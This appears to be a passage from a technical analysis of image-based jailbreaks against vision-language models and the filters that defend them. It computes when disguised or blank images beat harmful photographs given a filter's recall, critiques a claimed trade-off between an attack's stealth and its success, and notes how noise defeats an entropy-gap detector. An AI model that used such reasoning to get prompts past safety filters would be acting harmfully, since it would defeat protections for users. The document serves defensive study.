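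According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company's newer filter, Llama Guard 4, judges the text and image of a prompt together, isn't designed to classify images alone and doesn't support AI-generated ones. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card reports that the filter catches 41% of a model's harmful answers to prompts with one image and 61% to prompts with several, with a false-positive rate of 9% in both cases.

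Judging the prompt is harder than judging the answer. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* model card reports lower recall and more false positives for prompts, and gives the example of a user who attaches a picture and asks how to buy "this". Whether the request is harmful depends on both the picture and the question. ShieldGemma 2's developers say that it doesn't cover conversations that mix text and images, or harm that arises from combining a picture with overlaid text.

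Human reviewers don't necessarily notice more than filters. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared the two on brand safety, meaning whether an advertiser would want to appear beside some material. Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded the human reviewers' recall in two of three categories. The material wasn't made to jailbreak anything, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would spot an attack.

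### The break-even point

With a filter in place, an attack has to pass the filter and then work on the model:

overall success = chance of passing the filter × success rate once passed

Suppose the filter stops a share q of harmful pictures and lets every blank one through. In the HADES comparison on LLaVA-1.5, harmful photographs succeeded 68.13% of the time and blank images 54.13%. The two are equally good for the attacker when

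(1 − q) × 68.13 = 54.13

which gives q = 1 − 54.13/68.13, or about 20.5%. If the filter stops more than that, the blank image has the higher overall success rate. In MMJailBench, where dangerous scenes succeeded 43.22% of the time and nature pictures 35.49%, the break-even point is about 18%.

Even a fairly poor filter would reverse the harmful picture's advantage over a blank image. If a filter stopped 68.6% of harmful photographs, as OpenAI's did with violent images, their overall success rate on LLaVA-1.5 would fall to 21.4%. At the 14.9% recall for self-harm images, it would fall only to 58.0%, still above the blank image's rate. But the confidence interval for that recall runs from 7.3% to 22.2%, so the true value could be above or below the break-even point.

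The HADES requests cover violence, self-harm, animal abuse, financial crime and privacy in equal numbers. A photograph about fraud may show nothing that an image filter looks for. If a filter caught violence and self-harm photographs at the recall OpenAI measured but missed everything about financial crime and privacy, it would stop about 17% of all the photographs, or about 30% if it also caught animal abuse at the same rate as other violence. The break-even point lies between these two figures, so whether disguise helps the attacker may depend more on the subject of the request than on the average quality of the filter.

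False positives raise the break-even point. Blank images should always pass, but a filter may wrongly stop some nature pictures. If it stopped 10% of them, it would have to stop about 26% of the dangerous scenes, instead of 18%, to cancel their advantage.

There may also be no break-even point, depending on which harmless picture is used. In MMJailBench, pictures of relevant work settings slightly outperformed dangerous scenes, so by those figures the dangerous scenes had no advantage for a filter to cancel.

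#### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that whether a picture passes the filter is independent of whether it would work on the model. If that assumption is wrong, the success rate for all harmful pictures may not apply to those that get through.

Suppose half the harmful photographs are graphic and the filter stops only graphic ones. If graphic photographs succeed 80% of the time and mild ones 56.26%, the average is still 68.13%. But because the filter removes the more effective photographs, it needs to stop only 17.5% of all the harmful photographs to cancel their advantage. If the graphic ones are instead less effective, because they make the model refuse, the break-even point rises to about 24.9%.

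In the HADES experiments, more harmful pictures led to more harmful answers, which would lower the break-even point. A model with strong safety training on images might instead give less harmful answers to such pictures, which would raise it. The assumption could also fail because filters catch some subjects more reliably than others and models refuse some subjects more often.

The success rates come from models without the filters, and the recall figures come from images not used in these attacks. A direct test would run the same images through a filter and then a model, recording both results for each image. That would measure overall success without assuming the two results are independent.

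### Does stealth have to cost success?

Kao and colleagues argue that a jailbreak's success and its stealth are in fundamental conflict. If they are right, an attacker who makes an image less detectable must accept a lower success rate. Their argument starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

P_e ≥ (H(X) − I(X; Y₁, Y₂) − 1) / log₂|𝒳|

X is the harmful response the attacker wants, from a finite set 𝒳 with |𝒳| members. Y₁ is the text of the prompt and Y₂ is the image. P_e is the probability that the model's response differs from X. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, before anyone sees the prompt. The mutual information I(X; Y₁, Y₂) is how many bits the text and image together reduce that uncertainty by.

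Kao and colleagues illustrate the bound with a list of 1,730 banned words and phrases, for which log₂|𝒳| is about 10.76. If H(X) is 10 bits and the prompt reveals 4 of them, the probability of error is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10.76, or about 46%. If the prompt reveals 9 bits or more, the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't limit how low the probability of error can be.

The inequality proves that a model can't reliably produce one particular response if the prompt barely indicates which one. It doesn't prove that a more informative prompt will succeed, since a model may understand an explicit request and still refuse it. It also counts every response except that one as an error, while most jailbreak experiments count any harmful help as a success.

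The inequality does not involve what a person sees, so the mutual information can be high even when the picture shows nothing visibly harmful. A harmful request typed beside a blank image provides a lot of information about the response the attacker wants. The disguised pictures that Shayegani and colleagues made look like speckle or an ordinary scene, but they convey a harmful subject to the encoder.

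#### From information to pixels

Kao and colleagues connect the inequality to stealth through their entropy gap, the difference in pixel entropy between two regions of an image. They claim that minimising this gap, along with a similar gap in the text, minimises the mutual information. If so, a less conspicuous image would be less likely to succeed.

Their proof doesn't establish this. It shows only that the information can't exceed a ceiling that depends partly on the entropies of the two regions, R₁ and R₂. For the image, the relevant steps are

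H(Y₂) ≤ H(R₁) + H(R₂) ≤ √2 × √((H(R₁) − H(R₂))² + 2H(R₁)H(R₂))

Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it limits. Reducing the gap may not even lower the bound, because the product H(R₁)H(R₂) can rise at the same time. If both regions have an entropy of 7 bits, the gap is zero and the bound is 14. If one has 7 bits and the other has 1, the gap is 6 but the bound is only 10. The bound therefore allows more information in the image with no gap, the opposite of what the claimed trade-off requires.

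The entropy gap also measures only how varied the pixel values are, not what the image depicts. Even a strict trade-off between attack success and the gap would therefore not show whether attacks have to look benign to a person.

Their experiments give the trade-off only modest support. On Gemini, HADES images succeeded 25% of the time on average, compared with 17% for images the team designed to be less detectable. On GPT-4o, both averaged about 1%. The two kinds of image also differed in many other ways. On self-harm requests to Gemini, the less detectable images succeeded slightly more often (27% against 25%).

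#### The detector

Kao and colleagues' detector, which classifies images by their largest entropy gap, works well on the attacks it was built for. The researchers tested whether it could tell attack images from 150 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. On HADES images, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the subject. On images from MM-SafetyBench, another benchmark, it was 0.79 to 0.96. On images the team had designed to be less detectable, it was 0.45 to 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

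The high scores are probably due largely to layout. A HADES attack image stacks panels with very different amounts of detail, and few ImageNet photographs look like that. Posters, screenshots and comic strips often do, so harmless images of those kinds would make a harder test. When Chen and colleagues screened tiles individually, which removes the contrast between panels, pixel entropy and file size both did little better than guessing.

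Kao and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly addresses these two sets of attacks and that many techniques could get around it. When they added scattered black and white pixels to images, the false-positive rate reached 88.20%. Smoothing out the noise beforehand reduced the rate to 0.40% and added about 50 milliseconds per image.

### Different defences for different images

A filter for visible harm targets images that look harmful to a person, while a defence against hidden perturbations targets images that look benign but that the encoder represents differently. Neither helps when the image is an ordinary photograph and the harmful request is in the text.

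| Attack | Filter for visible harm | Defence against hidden perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised photograph of a stabbing | Can block it | Leaves it unchanged, since nothing is hidden |
| Optimised image that looks like a garden or speckle | Has nothing visible to detect | Can disrupt the hidden content |
| Ordinary photograph of a parked car with a typed request about car theft | Has nothing harmful to detect | Has nothing hidden to remove |

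If a service installs only the filter, attackers have a reason to disguise their images. The perturbation defence alone doesn't make openly harmful pictures any less effective. Even together, the two defences don't stop the car photograph, so the service has to rely on the model's refusals, a text filter or a check on the answer.

Checking the answer has the advantage of not depending on how the picture looks. Meta notes that an output filter also gives the model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt, so the user loses only harmful answers. If such a filter caught 41% of harmful answers regardless of the picture, success rates on LLaVA-1.5 would fall from 68.13% to 40.2% for harmful photographs and from 54.13% to 31.9% for blank images. Both attacks would lose the same share of their successes, so attackers would have no new reason to make the picture look benign.
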